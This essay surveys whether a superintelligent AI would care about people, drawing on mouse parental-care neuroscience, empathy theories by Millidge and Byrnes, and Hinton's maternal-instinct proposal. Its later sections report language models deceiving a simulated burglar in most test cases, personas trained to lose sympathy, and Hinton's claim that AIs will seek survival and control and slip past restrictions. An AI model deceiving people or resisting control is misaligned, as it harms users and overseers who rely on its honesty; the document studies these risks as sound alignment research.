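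Care can reach far beyond the relatives for whom it evolved, which is encouraging. But evolution needed relatives to get it started, and an AI has none. If AIs copied themselves and competed, two identical copies would have a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's reasoning we would expect them to look after each other.

### The circuits behind parental care

Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) stopped these attacks by activating certain neurons in the medial preoptic area, a small region deep in the brain. These neurons produce a signalling molecule called galanin. The researchers used a virus to make them sensitive to light, implanted an optical fibre, and switched on a blue light whenever the male touched a pup with his snout.

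Six male mice attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but in only 2 of 18 trials with it. When the light was on, they also groomed the pups, often at length. The light had no such effect on males whose neurons the virus had not made light-sensitive. Grooming was the only parental behaviour the light produced.

Wu and colleagues also used a toxin to kill the galanin neurons. Virgin females normally look after pups, but those that lost more than half of these neurons largely stopped, and some attacked them. Only 14 percent of mated males with that much damage cared for pups, compared with 75 percent of males in the control group. The damaged males still moved normally and fought other males as usual, though they were slower to mate. Killing a similar share of a different type of neuron in the same region didn't change the males' parenting.

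Male mice go through this change naturally. They still attack pups in the days after mating, but stop about three weeks later, when their own young would be due. They stay protective until pups reach the usual age of weaning. Then "the infanticidal instinct returns", according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015). Nothing suggests that a father is more intelligent while he is protective. In the light experiment, too, the male had found and touched the pup before the light came on, so the light presumably changed what he wanted to do with the pup, not whether he noticed it.

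In *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition* (2015), Marlin, Mitre and colleagues tested whether oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonding, would help virgin female mice start retrieving pups. Mouse pups separated from the nest make ultrasonic distress calls, and experienced mothers follow the sound and carry them back. Many virgin females ignore the calls. The researchers took virgins that did not retrieve pups, housed them with a mother and her litter, and injected them with either oxytocin or salt water. Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 females given oxytocin had retrieved a pup, compared with 6 of the 27 given salt water.

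Much of the effect came from the left auditory cortex, which processes sound. In inexperienced females, pup calls produced mismatched excitation and inhibition, so the cells did not respond reliably. Pairing the calls with oxytocin brought the two into balance, and the cells began to respond strongly. When the researchers temporarily shut down the left auditory cortex of experienced females, pup retrieval fell from 97 to 49 percent. Blocking the oxytocin receptors there had no significant effect once a female had learned to retrieve pups, so oxytocin seems to matter more for learning this behaviour than for maintaining it.

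This result is narrower than oxytocin's reputation as the love hormone suggests, because a mouse that hears pups better doesn't necessarily care about them more. *On oxytocin-sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*, a LessWrong post, works through the experiment and concludes that these neurons are not an important part of the explanation of human social instincts.

Oxytocin also affects motivation, though. According to *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell* (Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell, 2024), it helps change rodents' perception of pups from aversive to attractive, and mouse mothers that lack the receptor abandon their first litters. So a mouse may avoid a stranger's pup, attack it or carry it home, depending on hormones, experience and the activity of a few kinds of cell.

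### From infants to everyone else

Maternal care would do humanity little good if it applied only to infants, but the philosopher Patricia Churchland argues in her book *Braintrust* (2011) that evolution widened it. On her account, brains first evolved to look after the animal's own body, through pain, hunger and fear. In mammals, the same systems came to respond also to the needs of the young, so that a mother is distressed when her infant is cold or lost. Further changes extended this concern to mates, relatives and friends. Darwin had suspected something similar, and called the pleasure animals take in company "probably an extension of the parental or filial affections".

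Until recently there was little direct evidence for this. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 study by Weizhe Hong's group at UCLA of mice that comfort stressed adults by grooming them. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting adults. When the researchers silenced neurons in the medial preoptic area that had been active around pups, the mice comforted adults less. Both kinds of care released dopamine in the brain's reward centre through a shared pathway. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) independently identified a connection between the same two regions that becomes active when mothers interact with their pups.

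That is good evidence that evolution reused parental machinery for other purposes, at least in mice. It's less clear that the mice are trying to help. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that some researchers suspect rodents in such experiments are only trying to avoid being alarmed by an agitated companion.

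Care for others also depends on upbringing. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, another 2026 study, compared mice that lived alone from weaning with mice that grew up in groups. As adults, the isolated mice sniffed stressed partners as much as the group-raised mice did, but groomed them no more than they groomed calm partners.

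Hrdy theorizes that humans came to care about each other so much because mothers could not raise children alone. A chimpanzee mother carries her baby everywhere and won't hand it to other chimpanzees, since they may seize and eat it. Human children take much longer to become independent. By one estimate Hrdy cites, each needs 10 to 13 million calories before it can feed itself, far more than a mother gathering wild food can provide alone.

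Among the Efé, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, babies spend 60 percent of the day with people other than their mothers by the age of eighteen weeks, and they have fourteen different carers on average. The Efé are at the high end, but *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that across many present-day cultures, people other than the mother provide an average of about half of all childcare after early infancy. Biologists call this cooperative breeding. It works only if the helpers have some motive to help, and in humans the helpers often aren't relatives.

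### When mothers stop caring

Mothers' care has always depended on circumstances, though people who want an AI to care for humanity often take a mother's love as the model, as Hinton does. In 1780, according to the Paris police, 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in the city were nursed by women other than their mothers. Parents sent most of these babies to wet-nurses in the countryside, where 30 to 40 percent died, compared with about 20 percent of those nursed at home. Thousands of other mothers left their babies at foundling homes, where most soon died.

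Hrdy argues that maternal instinct can be real and still depend on conditions. Some historians and philosophers concluded that it is a myth because so many mothers sent their babies away. But most of the mothers who used wet-nurses had to work, and they paid for the best care they could afford. None of the supposedly indifferent mothers was breastfeeding, so they missed much of the contact and the hormonal changes that normally attach a mother to her baby.

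Hrdy supports this with a disturbing experiment from a Paris charity hospital. In 1831, 24 percent of women who gave birth there abandoned their babies at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then forced one group of poor women to stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days. The share who abandoned them fell to 10 percent, although nobody knows what happened to the families later. According to Hrdy, it is as if two systems affect a mother's decision, one based on conscious thoughts about money and the future and the other on physical contact with the baby. For these women, the conscious thoughts were reasons to give the baby up.

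Other mammals make similar trade-offs. In one long-term study, prairie dog mothers abandoned about 10 percent of litters at birth, and the mothers who did so were usually underweight. Tamarins are small South American monkeys that raise their young cooperatively. In one colony, a mother had a 12 percent chance of abandoning her newborns if she had older offspring to help her, and a 57 percent chance if she had no help. Hrdy contrasts this with most other monkeys and apes, whose mothers very rarely abandon an infant. So raising young cooperatively, which may have made humans unusually helpful to each other, also seems to have made mothers' commitment more conditional.

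All this fits Hamilton's rule, because a mother who wears herself out on an infant that is likely to die may lose the chance to raise several others. Mammalian care gives way when other goals compete for the same resources, and a superintelligence would have such goals even though it would not face a nursing mother's trade-offs. Mammalian care is also narrow in scope. Darwin thought animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community, and that lions and tigers, which he classed as unsocial, feel it only for their own young.

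### Do clever animals care more?

Octopuses are the usual example of intelligence with little social life. They have about 500 million neurons and can open jars and find their way through mazes. Most live alone, and many will eat smaller octopuses. A female guards her eggs for weeks or months, typically without eating, and dies around the time they hatch. Despite this extreme devotion, she never raises her young, and she has no family or group to which her care could spread. So evolution can produce a good problem-solver without much concern for others.

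An optimist could object that octopuses aren't all that intelligent. Apes, elephants, dolphins, parrots and crows are mostly social, and humans, the most intelligent species, are among the most social. Perhaps an animal can't become highly intelligent without social instincts, in which case a superintelligence might need them too.

Intelligence doesn't seem to bring concern for others with it. Researchers have tested this by giving animals a chance to benefit a companion with little or no sacrifice. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that bonobos, among our closest relatives, failed two such tests. Ravens, famous for solving puzzles, generally didn't pass valuable tokens to a companion when they had nothing to gain.

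Common marmosets did much better, though they aren't considered the most intelligent primates. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, an adult with food will often call the young over and wait for them to take it, and captive groups may share up to 80 percent of the food they get in tests. Marmosets, like tamarins, raise their young cooperatively. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015) reports that unprompted helping correlates with shared infant care across many primate species and is highest in humans and the marmoset family.

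The pattern has exceptions. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists two cooperative breeders, cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, among the species that have failed helping tests. Chimpanzees also failed some tests but have helped in others. In Burkart's own sample of 49 marmosets, groups with more female helpers were less generous, perhaps because those females could compete to breed. Shared child-rearing doesn't guarantee kindness, but intelligence predicts it even less well, since marmosets help their companions in ways that bonobos apparently don't.

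Social life may also have helped produce intelligence, rather than intelligence producing concern. Animals that live in groups have to keep track of allies and rivals, which favors better brains. In humans, large brains need a long childhood, which requires many helpers. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, a 2025 review, argues that shared care came early in this process and helped drive the rest. If that's right, our ancestors had to care for each other before they could become as intelligent as we are.

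An AI doesn't need to be raised in this way. Its developers supply the electricity and computers, and it can become more capable without anyone carrying it or sharing food with it. Intelligence and social life are linked in animals, seemingly because a large brain is hard to grow in a body that has to eat. AI companies have found another way to produce intelligence.

### Mammalian values by design

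Some researchers think developers should deliberately give an AI the mammalian ingredients. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values consist of three things: the values humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on old brain structures well below the cortex, which does most of our reasoning.

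Sarma and Hay suggest starting an AI with a rough, uncertain version of these mammalian values and letting it refine them by observing people. The AI would then need fewer examples to learn what humans want, so it would have fewer chances to make a terrible mistake while learning, such as a household robot cooking the family pet for dinner because it is nutritious.

They do not assume that an AI would already have any of these values. They call that assumption anthropomorphic bias, the habit of expecting an arbitrary AI to behave like a human. An example is predicting that a superintelligence will love us because intelligent mammals love their children. They think safety may require anthropomorphic design, which means building a particular AI to resemble the human mind in certain important ways. This could involve studying how mammals come to love their children in order to build something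 similar.

The distinction is useful, but the proposal is optimistic about mammals. Sarma and Hay hope that many conflicts between human cultures are only conflicts between positions, with compatible values underneath. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, one may really want spice and the other noodles, and both will be happy with Thai. In other conflicts, the underlying interests are themselves incompatible. This can happen without any cultural difference, as when a tamarin mother abandons twins who need her to stay.

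Designers would also have to choose among the seven systems, because mammals have one for rage as well as one for care. The virgin males that Wu and colleagues studied already had the neurons for looking after pups, along with other circuits that led them to attack.

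## Would an AI that understands suffering also feel sympathy?

Mammals have dedicated circuits for looking after their young, but some researchers think a basic form of empathy doesn't need one. In their view, a mind understands others partly by using the same machinery it uses for itself, so another's pain registers partly as its own. If that's right, a superintelligence might sympathise with people simply because it understands them well.

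### The case that empathy comes free

Sutskever's remark about the brain modelling other creatures with its own circuits is a short version of this idea. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, gives a much fuller one. He starts from a problem that any learning animal faces. The brain has a few built-in rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but it has to judge an enormous number of situations, including imaginary ones. It can't try them all. So it learns a "reward model", which estimates how good or bad a situation would be from its resemblance to situations the animal has experienced. The argument then goes like this:

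1. An efficient brain stores similar things in similar ways. Being in pain gets much the same internal code whether the sufferer is oneself or somebody else, because separate concepts for self and others would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn.
2. The reward model gives similar scores to similar codes, and it has learned that one's own pain is bad.
3. It therefore scores another's pain as somewhat bad too, even though nothing bad has happened to the animal itself.
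4. The animal chooses plans with good scores, so it will make some effort to prevent the other's pain.

Strictly speaking, the third step is an error. But it would give even an agent with purely selfish rewards some concern for others.

Millidge's theory predicts that empathy is strongest towards those who resemble us, and people do empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to humans. It also predicts that nearly all mammals have some empathy. Rats, for instance, refuse to pull a lever that gives them food if it also gives another rat a painful shock.

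The same thing could happen in an AI with a learned reward model, especially if it was trained on human writing. Such an AI might represent human experiences in much the same way as its own. Millidge is less sure about an AI that is spread across a data centre, has no body and has a mind that anyone can copy. He suggests that larger models may empathise more widely because they generalise better, but admits they may also make finer distinctions.

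Millidge doesn't think that understanding suffering is enough to produce sympathy. Any powerful learner should become good at working out what others think and feel, because this helps it predict what they will do. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which plans perfectly towards a fixed goal, would simulate your mind in detail and feel nothing when it hurt you. Millidge's hope depends on the AI having to learn what is good and bad by generalising from experience.

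### Why the feeling might not last

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies human social instincts in the hope of making AI safer, accepts that the error in the third step would happen. But he argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a competent learner would soon correct it.

He compares tofu with feta. Both are foods, they look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork. But liking one doesn't make adults who have tasted both like the other. Eating them has different consequences, so the brain has to tell them apart, and each mouthful corrects any mistaken expectation about the taste.

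"Me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" are also similar in some ways and different in others. I taste the tofu and feel full only when I'm the one eating it. If my reward model predicted that I would get pleasure from Ahmed's meal, the prediction would be wrong, and the model would adjust. The same goes for Ahmed being comfortable or happy. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he thinks such spillover "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime".

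One commenter on the essay defended the optimistic view by arguing that the easiest way to predict people is to simulate them in one's own brain, and that doing so will produce similar feelings. Another gave the counterexample of a player who comes from behind to win a strategy game, models the opponent's dismay very well, and chuckles. A more accurate simulation would presumably just make the win more enjoyable.

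A third commenter suggested that the correction might never happen, because young social animals depend on others, whose well-being really does predict their own. Byrnes replied that children also learn not to drive cars, but drop this rule as soon as they are old enough. A child has selfish reasons to want healthy, happy parents, but most of these reasons disappear once the child can earn a living. A superintelligence that no longer needed people would likewise lose most of its selfish reasons to care about their well-being.

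In the comments on his own essay, Millidge agreed that the effect would probably disappear under strong optimisation, and that people become less sensitive to suffering they see often. He suspects that where empathy lasts, other parts of the brain supply real rewards and punishments. He still thinks developers could strengthen the initial spillover through training, but the resulting concern would be designed rather than emergent.

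Byrnes's argument applies best to an agent that keeps learning from its own rewards. If developers stopped training an AI before it had corrected the error, some of the spillover could remain. But a superintelligence would not find the distinction difficult, and longer or better training would leave less of the error.

### What would keep the feeling going

People feel sympathy for others all their lives, so Byrnes thinks something in the brain must keep rewarding it. *Social drives 1* (2025) uses the example of a spider to explain what this would require.

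An animal should avoid a big spider it can see and be wary of one it knows is nearby but can't see. Evolution could build a detector for the visible spider, because spiders have a typical look, but not for the hidden one, because nothing reaches the eyes. The two cases are connected only by the many ideas they share, and the result depends on where in the system the brain uses that resemblance.

If the brain generalised only after the reward signal, an animal punished whenever it saw a spider would at first expect a hidden spider to be bad too. But no punishment would come when the spider was hidden, so the animal would learn that hidden spiders are fine, and it could avoid the punishment by closing its eyes.

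Suppose the brain also generalises before the reward signal is issued. One part learns which thoughts go with seeing a spider, and the thought of a hidden spider activates it too. Its output feeds into the circuit that issues rewards and punishments, so the thought brings a real punishment. The fear lasts because the animal expected something bad and got it, which leaves no error to correct.

Sympathy for a friend who is ill in another country has to work in the second way, because no sense organ can detect the friend's suffering. The concern can last if believing that the friend is suffering causes real displeasure, but not if it causes only a mistaken prediction of displeasure, which the brain will learn to ignore.

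There are two possible reasons why the earlier part of the system doesn't learn to tell self from other too. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses the example of watching someone take a punch in the stomach, which has enough in common with being punched to make the watcher cringe a little. He calls this brief, involuntary echo a "transient empathetic simulation". False alarms do little harm, whereas failing to tense up before a real punch could mean serious injury. In the discussion of his 2024 essay, Byrnes pointed out that if a flash in the corner of your eye came before a punch only 2 percent of the time, it would still be worth cringing every time. So the brain presumably corrects such errors very slowly. He has also suggested that the brain may recognise when a thought is about someone else and withhold the correction.

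### Four social rewards

The echo of another's feeling doesn't have to produce kindness. Byrnes proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old regions deep in the brain, turns it into one of four kinds of reward. Which one depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether they are thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
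|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* treats sympathy and the desire for approval as closely related. In its account, compassion amounts to wanting another person to feel pleasure, and the wish to be liked amounts to wanting that person to feel pleasure when they think about you.

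Schadenfreude requires as much understanding as sympathy does. Byrnes imagines that Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased because it hurt her, and he wouldn't be pleased if he learned that she secretly enjoyed it. So an AI with the whole circuit could be dangerous to anyone it classed as an enemy, and understanding them better wouldn't reduce the danger.

All this is a hypothesis. Byrnes describes the neuron groups in his circuit as hypothesised, and the latest version of his proposal, a May 2026 preprint, still has "a sketch" in its title. The mouse experiments on parental care show that a few cells in this part of the brain can determine whether a mouse attacks a pup or grooms it. That makes a circuit of this general kind believable, but it doesn't show that humans have this particular one. A commenter on *Social drives 1* objected that people can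 feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while opposing the soldier's side, which is hard to explain if a single friend-or-enemy setting decides the response.

### How sympathy teaches people to look away

If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, you can get relief either by helping the friend or by no longer thinking about them. Both produce the same kind of reward signal, and the second is often much easier.

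Byrnes lists several other ways to avoid the unpleasantness. People can stop seeing the sufferer as a person, for instance by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face. They can come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. Each of these thoughts brings some relief, so the brain learns to think them more often, even without deliberate effort.

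Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks other drives keep their attention there. People enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, anxiety makes some things hard to ignore, and love makes people want to think about each other. An AI with sympathy alone would lack these other drives. It might also have far more control over its attention than a person has, and little reason to think about people who had no power over it.

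A commenter on Millidge's essay said he doesn't watch how hamburger meat is made because he likes burgers and expects that watching would put him off them.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths are the closest human equivalent to an AI that understands suffering and isn't moved by it. Many can tell what other people feel, and some use this to manipulate others, but seeing someone in distress affects them much less than it affects most people.

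When people see someone else in pain, their brain activity usually partly overlaps with their response to their own pain. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) cites two studies in which people with psychopathic traits showed less of this overlap. It also cites research on people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, who show more overlap than usual in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy.

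Questionnaires separate the two kinds of empathy more directly. In the human part of *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), people with stronger antisocial traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism) had much less affective empathy. Cognitive empathy didn't follow the same pattern, and the most narcissistic people scored higher on it.

The researchers then trained language models on personas with these traits and gave them the same empathy questionnaire. On one of its scales, those who react to others' distress with the wrong emotion, such as pleasure, score low. The original models averaged 4.64 on this scale, the psychopathic ones 2.89 and the Machiavellian ones 2.39. The narcissistic models' cognitive empathy rose from 3.62 to 4.16. These scores reflect how the models describe themselves, which may differ from how they would treat others. But they suggest that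 a little extra training can remove a model's apparent sympathy without removing its understanding.

Psychopathy isn't a perfect comparison, because psychopaths often have other problems. Millidge mentions poor emotional control, weak emotions in general, reckless risk-taking and difficulty learning from punishment. He concludes that they have a faulty reward model, and that their lack of empathy is one result. On this view, a superintelligence that learned well might not resemble a psychopath. Byrnes's theory suggests another explanation, that the same circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval, and is weak in psychopaths. This would fit his observation that some psychopaths seem to have almost no desire for others to like them.

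### Agents that share each other's needs

Researchers can test the difference between knowing and caring in simple artificial agents. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built small simulated worlds where agents had to eat to keep up their energy. In one, an agent with access to food could eat it or carry it to a trapped partner that couldn't reach any.

Some agents could observe the partner's energy level, a simple form of cognitive empathy. For others, the partner's need became part of their own need:

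*D* = *D*<sub>self</sub> + 0.5 × *D*<sub>partner</sub>

Here *D* is the total need, and the agent gets a reward whenever *D* falls. The agent therefore immediately gains from any act that reduces the partner's need by more than twice as much as it increases the agent's own. This condition is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of one half.

The agents that only observed their partners never learned to feed them, and their pairs lasted about 350 time steps. Pairs with shared needs alone lasted about 2,100 steps, and pairs that also had observation lasted up to 2,800. Without observation, sharing needs worked less well because the agent couldn't tell when its partner was hungry and handed over food indiscriminately.

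One version of the experiment comes close to testing the idea that minds understand others by using their own machinery. Each agent had an outward "expression" that depended on its energy level, and it learned to read its own expression before using the same skill to read its partner's. Agents that did this without sharing the partner's need still didn't help the partner. But the networks were tiny and received the partner's state as a separate input, so Millidge's spillover had little chance to occur.

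Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the result in an even simpler agent whose every calculation can be inspected. In a one-step version, the agent gave its food away only when the partner's distress counted at least 91 percent as much as its own. Helping left the agent with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a longer task where living used up more energy, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tried saved the partner. Sanyal also points out that without coupling, the partner's state could not affect this agent's choices, so the experiment can't show that observation never leads to helping in more complex systems.

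In both experiments, the researchers made the partner's distress an input to the agent's reward signal, as Byrnes says is necessary. The agents couldn't unlearn this connection because relieving the partner actually rewarded them, but they didn't develop it themselves.

### Training models to represent self and other alike

Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio have tried to create the overlap directly in larger systems, using a method called self-other overlap training. They first described it in *Self-Other Overlap*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, and tested it on three language models in their paper later that year.

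The training used pairs of prompts that differ only in who they are about. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intends to steal it, and the model has to recommend a room to him. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at one layer for each prompt, measured the average squared difference between the two recordings, and adjusted the model to reduce it.

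They then tested whether the models would deceive Bob. The model knows which of two rooms contains an expensive object, and wants to steal it. Bob wants it too and asks where it is. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Each model answered 250 variations, and the researchers repeated the training five times:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
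|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little general ability and could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95 percent of the time. This matters because an assistant that confused itself with its user might make itself a sandwich when the user asked for one.

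The results carried over to some new situations. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100 percent to zero in the two larger models, but Mistral kept deceiving Bob almost every time. Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. Adding overlap training made it behave much more like an honest agent, even though deception still earned rewards.

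These effects are large, but they concern honesty in a narrow setting, not sympathy. A model can become more willing to tell a burglar where the valuables are without becoming kinder. The training prompts were also very close to the test. A model that treats "recommend a room to Bob" like "recommend a room to yourself" will name the room with the expensive object, whether or not it cares about Bob. In Gemma, the overlap didn't increase on the researchers' original measure, so they turned to a different set of layers, where it did.

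Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and they want to test the method on models that deliberately hide their intentions. A later project, *Artificial Empathy* (2026), is inspired by their work but describes it as "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that the method depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. The project aims to give artificial empathy a firmer theoretical basis.

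Byrnes's objection applies here as well. Overlap training makes the model's representations of itself and others more similar, but later training could make them diverge again if it rewards the model for treating itself and others differently.

### Would consciousness change the answer?

Some people think the answer depends entirely on whether the AI is conscious. Pearce does, because he thinks a machine without experiences can't know what pain is. Others argue that human concern draws on our own capacity to suffer, so an AI without that capacity might understand harm as a fact about people and have no reason to care about it.

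Those who think consciousness matters less focus on what causes an agent to act. Byrnes explains sympathy through reward signals and learning, an explanation that doesn't depend on whether anyone feels the rewards. Sanyal's food-sharing agent carries food to its partner, though Sanyal doesn't claim that it is conscious or has empathy. If the aim is to protect people, an AI that reliably helped them would be enough, even if it felt nothing.

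Consciousness doesn't seem to be enough for sympathy either. Psychopaths are conscious, and so are people who enjoy a rival's humiliation. Even if Pearce is right that a complete representation of another's pain would hurt, a superintelligence might never need such a representation. A doctor can diagnose and treat a kidney stone without feeling the pain, and an AI could predict and manipulate people in the same way.

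A conscious AI might still be easier to make sympathetic, if feelings are a good way to connect another's distress to one's own motives. Many people think it would be wrong to create an AI that can suffer, but if its concern for humans depended on that ability, developers who removed the ability could remove the concern too.

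## Could maternal care be built into an AI, and would it last?

Geoffrey Hinton has the best-known plan for making a superintelligence care about people. He wants developers to give AI the equivalent of a mother's instincts, so that it will look after people even when they can no longer make it obey. He proposed this in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, and has returned to it in talks and interviews since.

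### What Hinton proposes

Hinton thinks any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Tech companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but he said at the conference that this is "not going to work" because AIs much smarter than people will find ways around the restrictions (Egan, 2025, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*). He thinks they might control us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

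He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. If AIs felt about people as mothers feel about their babies, their greater intelligence would matter less. He said that if AI doesn't parent people, it will replace them.

Hinton has since made the requirement more precise, saying at a talk in Toronto in spring 2026 that AIs have to care more about us than about themselves (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*). He also thinks only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. He called the idea of caring AI "the best I can do here, so far". In a 2025 interview with GZERO Media, he presented it as a possible area for cooperation between governments, and at Ai4 he had argued that every country wants AI to support people and not replace them.

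Fortune (2026) describes the proposal as "deliberately engineering" models to want to care for people, so it does not predict that AI will become maternal by itself. Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to do it. Asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered, "Not really." In September 2026, he said of existing systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

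### The critics

Some critics object to how the proposal portrays motherhood. In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily intentionally, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She prefers governance and accountability. In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré asks whether a maternal instinct exists.

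Hinton's plan could equally be based on a devoted father or nurse, and he also wants regulation, including independent evaluators who test AI models. In the interview with Zhao, he said that the AI's care would be unconditional, like a mother's. That comparison is misleading. Real mothers' care often depends on their health, their income and how much help they have, so an AI that copied it faithfully would not care unconditionally.

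The philosopher Paul Thagard has a more basic objection, which Boran summarises. Human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. At best, a machine could simulate caring, and that wouldn't guarantee how the machine would behave when its incentives changed.

The first half of this objection seems too strong. Hormones affect a mother's behaviour by changing her motives, and very simple artificial agents with no hormones will feed a hungry partner if the partner's hunger counts as part of their own need. The second half is harder to answer. A system that has only learned to look caring could stop as soon as something else served its goals better, and people might not be able to tell it apart from one that cared.

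Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years" in a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun wants developers to hardwire AI so that it can pursue only the objectives people give it, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, with many simpler rules below them, such as not running people over. He thinks these guardrails would do for an AI what instincts do for animals.

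Hinton's and LeCun's plans are less alike than LeCun suggests, because LeCun's relies on submission, which Hinton expects to fail. LeCun's plan also requires developers to write empathy directly into a system. That is much harder than writing a rule against running people over, and today's training methods shape an AI's goals only indirectly.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, said at the same conference that motherhood was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. She had explained her general view in a 2024 *Issues in Science and Technology* interview, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*. If AI is a tool, it has no values of its own, and the people who build and govern it remain responsible.

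Li and Hinton mainly disagree about whether a superintelligence would be a tool or have aims of its own. People don't need a tool to love them, but if a superintelligence has its own aims, as Hinton expects, calling it a tool won't give anyone control over it. Li's concern about dignity would still apply, because people in the position of babies wouldn't run their own lives. Hinton partly accepts this. He contrasts AI mothers with AI assistants by saying "you can't fire your mother", and he has said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people to get things done.

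Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, suggested building collaborative relationships between humans and AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. That might work while people have something to offer, but Hinton's proposal is meant for a time when they may not.

### How does a baby control its mother?

A baby has power over its mother only through her own reactions. Its crying gets her up at night because her brain makes the sound hard to ignore. The same crying would not make a hungry fox feed the baby. Evolution put this mechanism inside the mother, and the baby couldn't repair it if it broke.

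In Hinton's plan, developers have to do what evolution did. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, sets out what this would involve for an AI that learns as a human brain does. He doesn't think love for humanity needs separate treatment, because the engineering behind companionate love is probably much like the engineering behind sympathy and the desire for approval. The AI would need three things:

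1. Concepts of human emotions that the reward function can use. Either the AI has similar emotions itself, or programmers find the concepts inside the trained system and label them.
2. A tendency to apply these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person.
3. A reward or punishment that depends on what it then believes the person feels.

Byrnes has only rough ideas for each. For the first, he would like a complete model of how human emotions work, which nobody has.

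The second is the counterpart of the baby's cry. Byrnes thinks humans recognise other people partly through innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. If an AI's detectors missed some people, it would be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. The detectors can also respond to the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and an AI that cared about the welfare of teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed. Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors to people alone and let animals benefit from people's concern for them.

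LeCun finds some encouragement in these errors. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his point that parental drives also lead humans and many other species to look after helpless or cute creatures of other species, including ones they might otherwise eat. People would be another species to an AI. But the kindness LeCun describes depends on looking helpless or cute, and many animals that look neither get eaten.

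Hinton mentioned social pressure as well as instinct. A mother who neglects her baby faces pressure from relatives, neighbours and the law, and the people applying it have about as much power as she does. Humans could not put that kind of pressure on a superintelligence, but other superintelligences could. This is one way to understand Hinton's hope that caring AIs will protect us from rogue ones, though the pressure would only work if most of the powerful AIs already cared.

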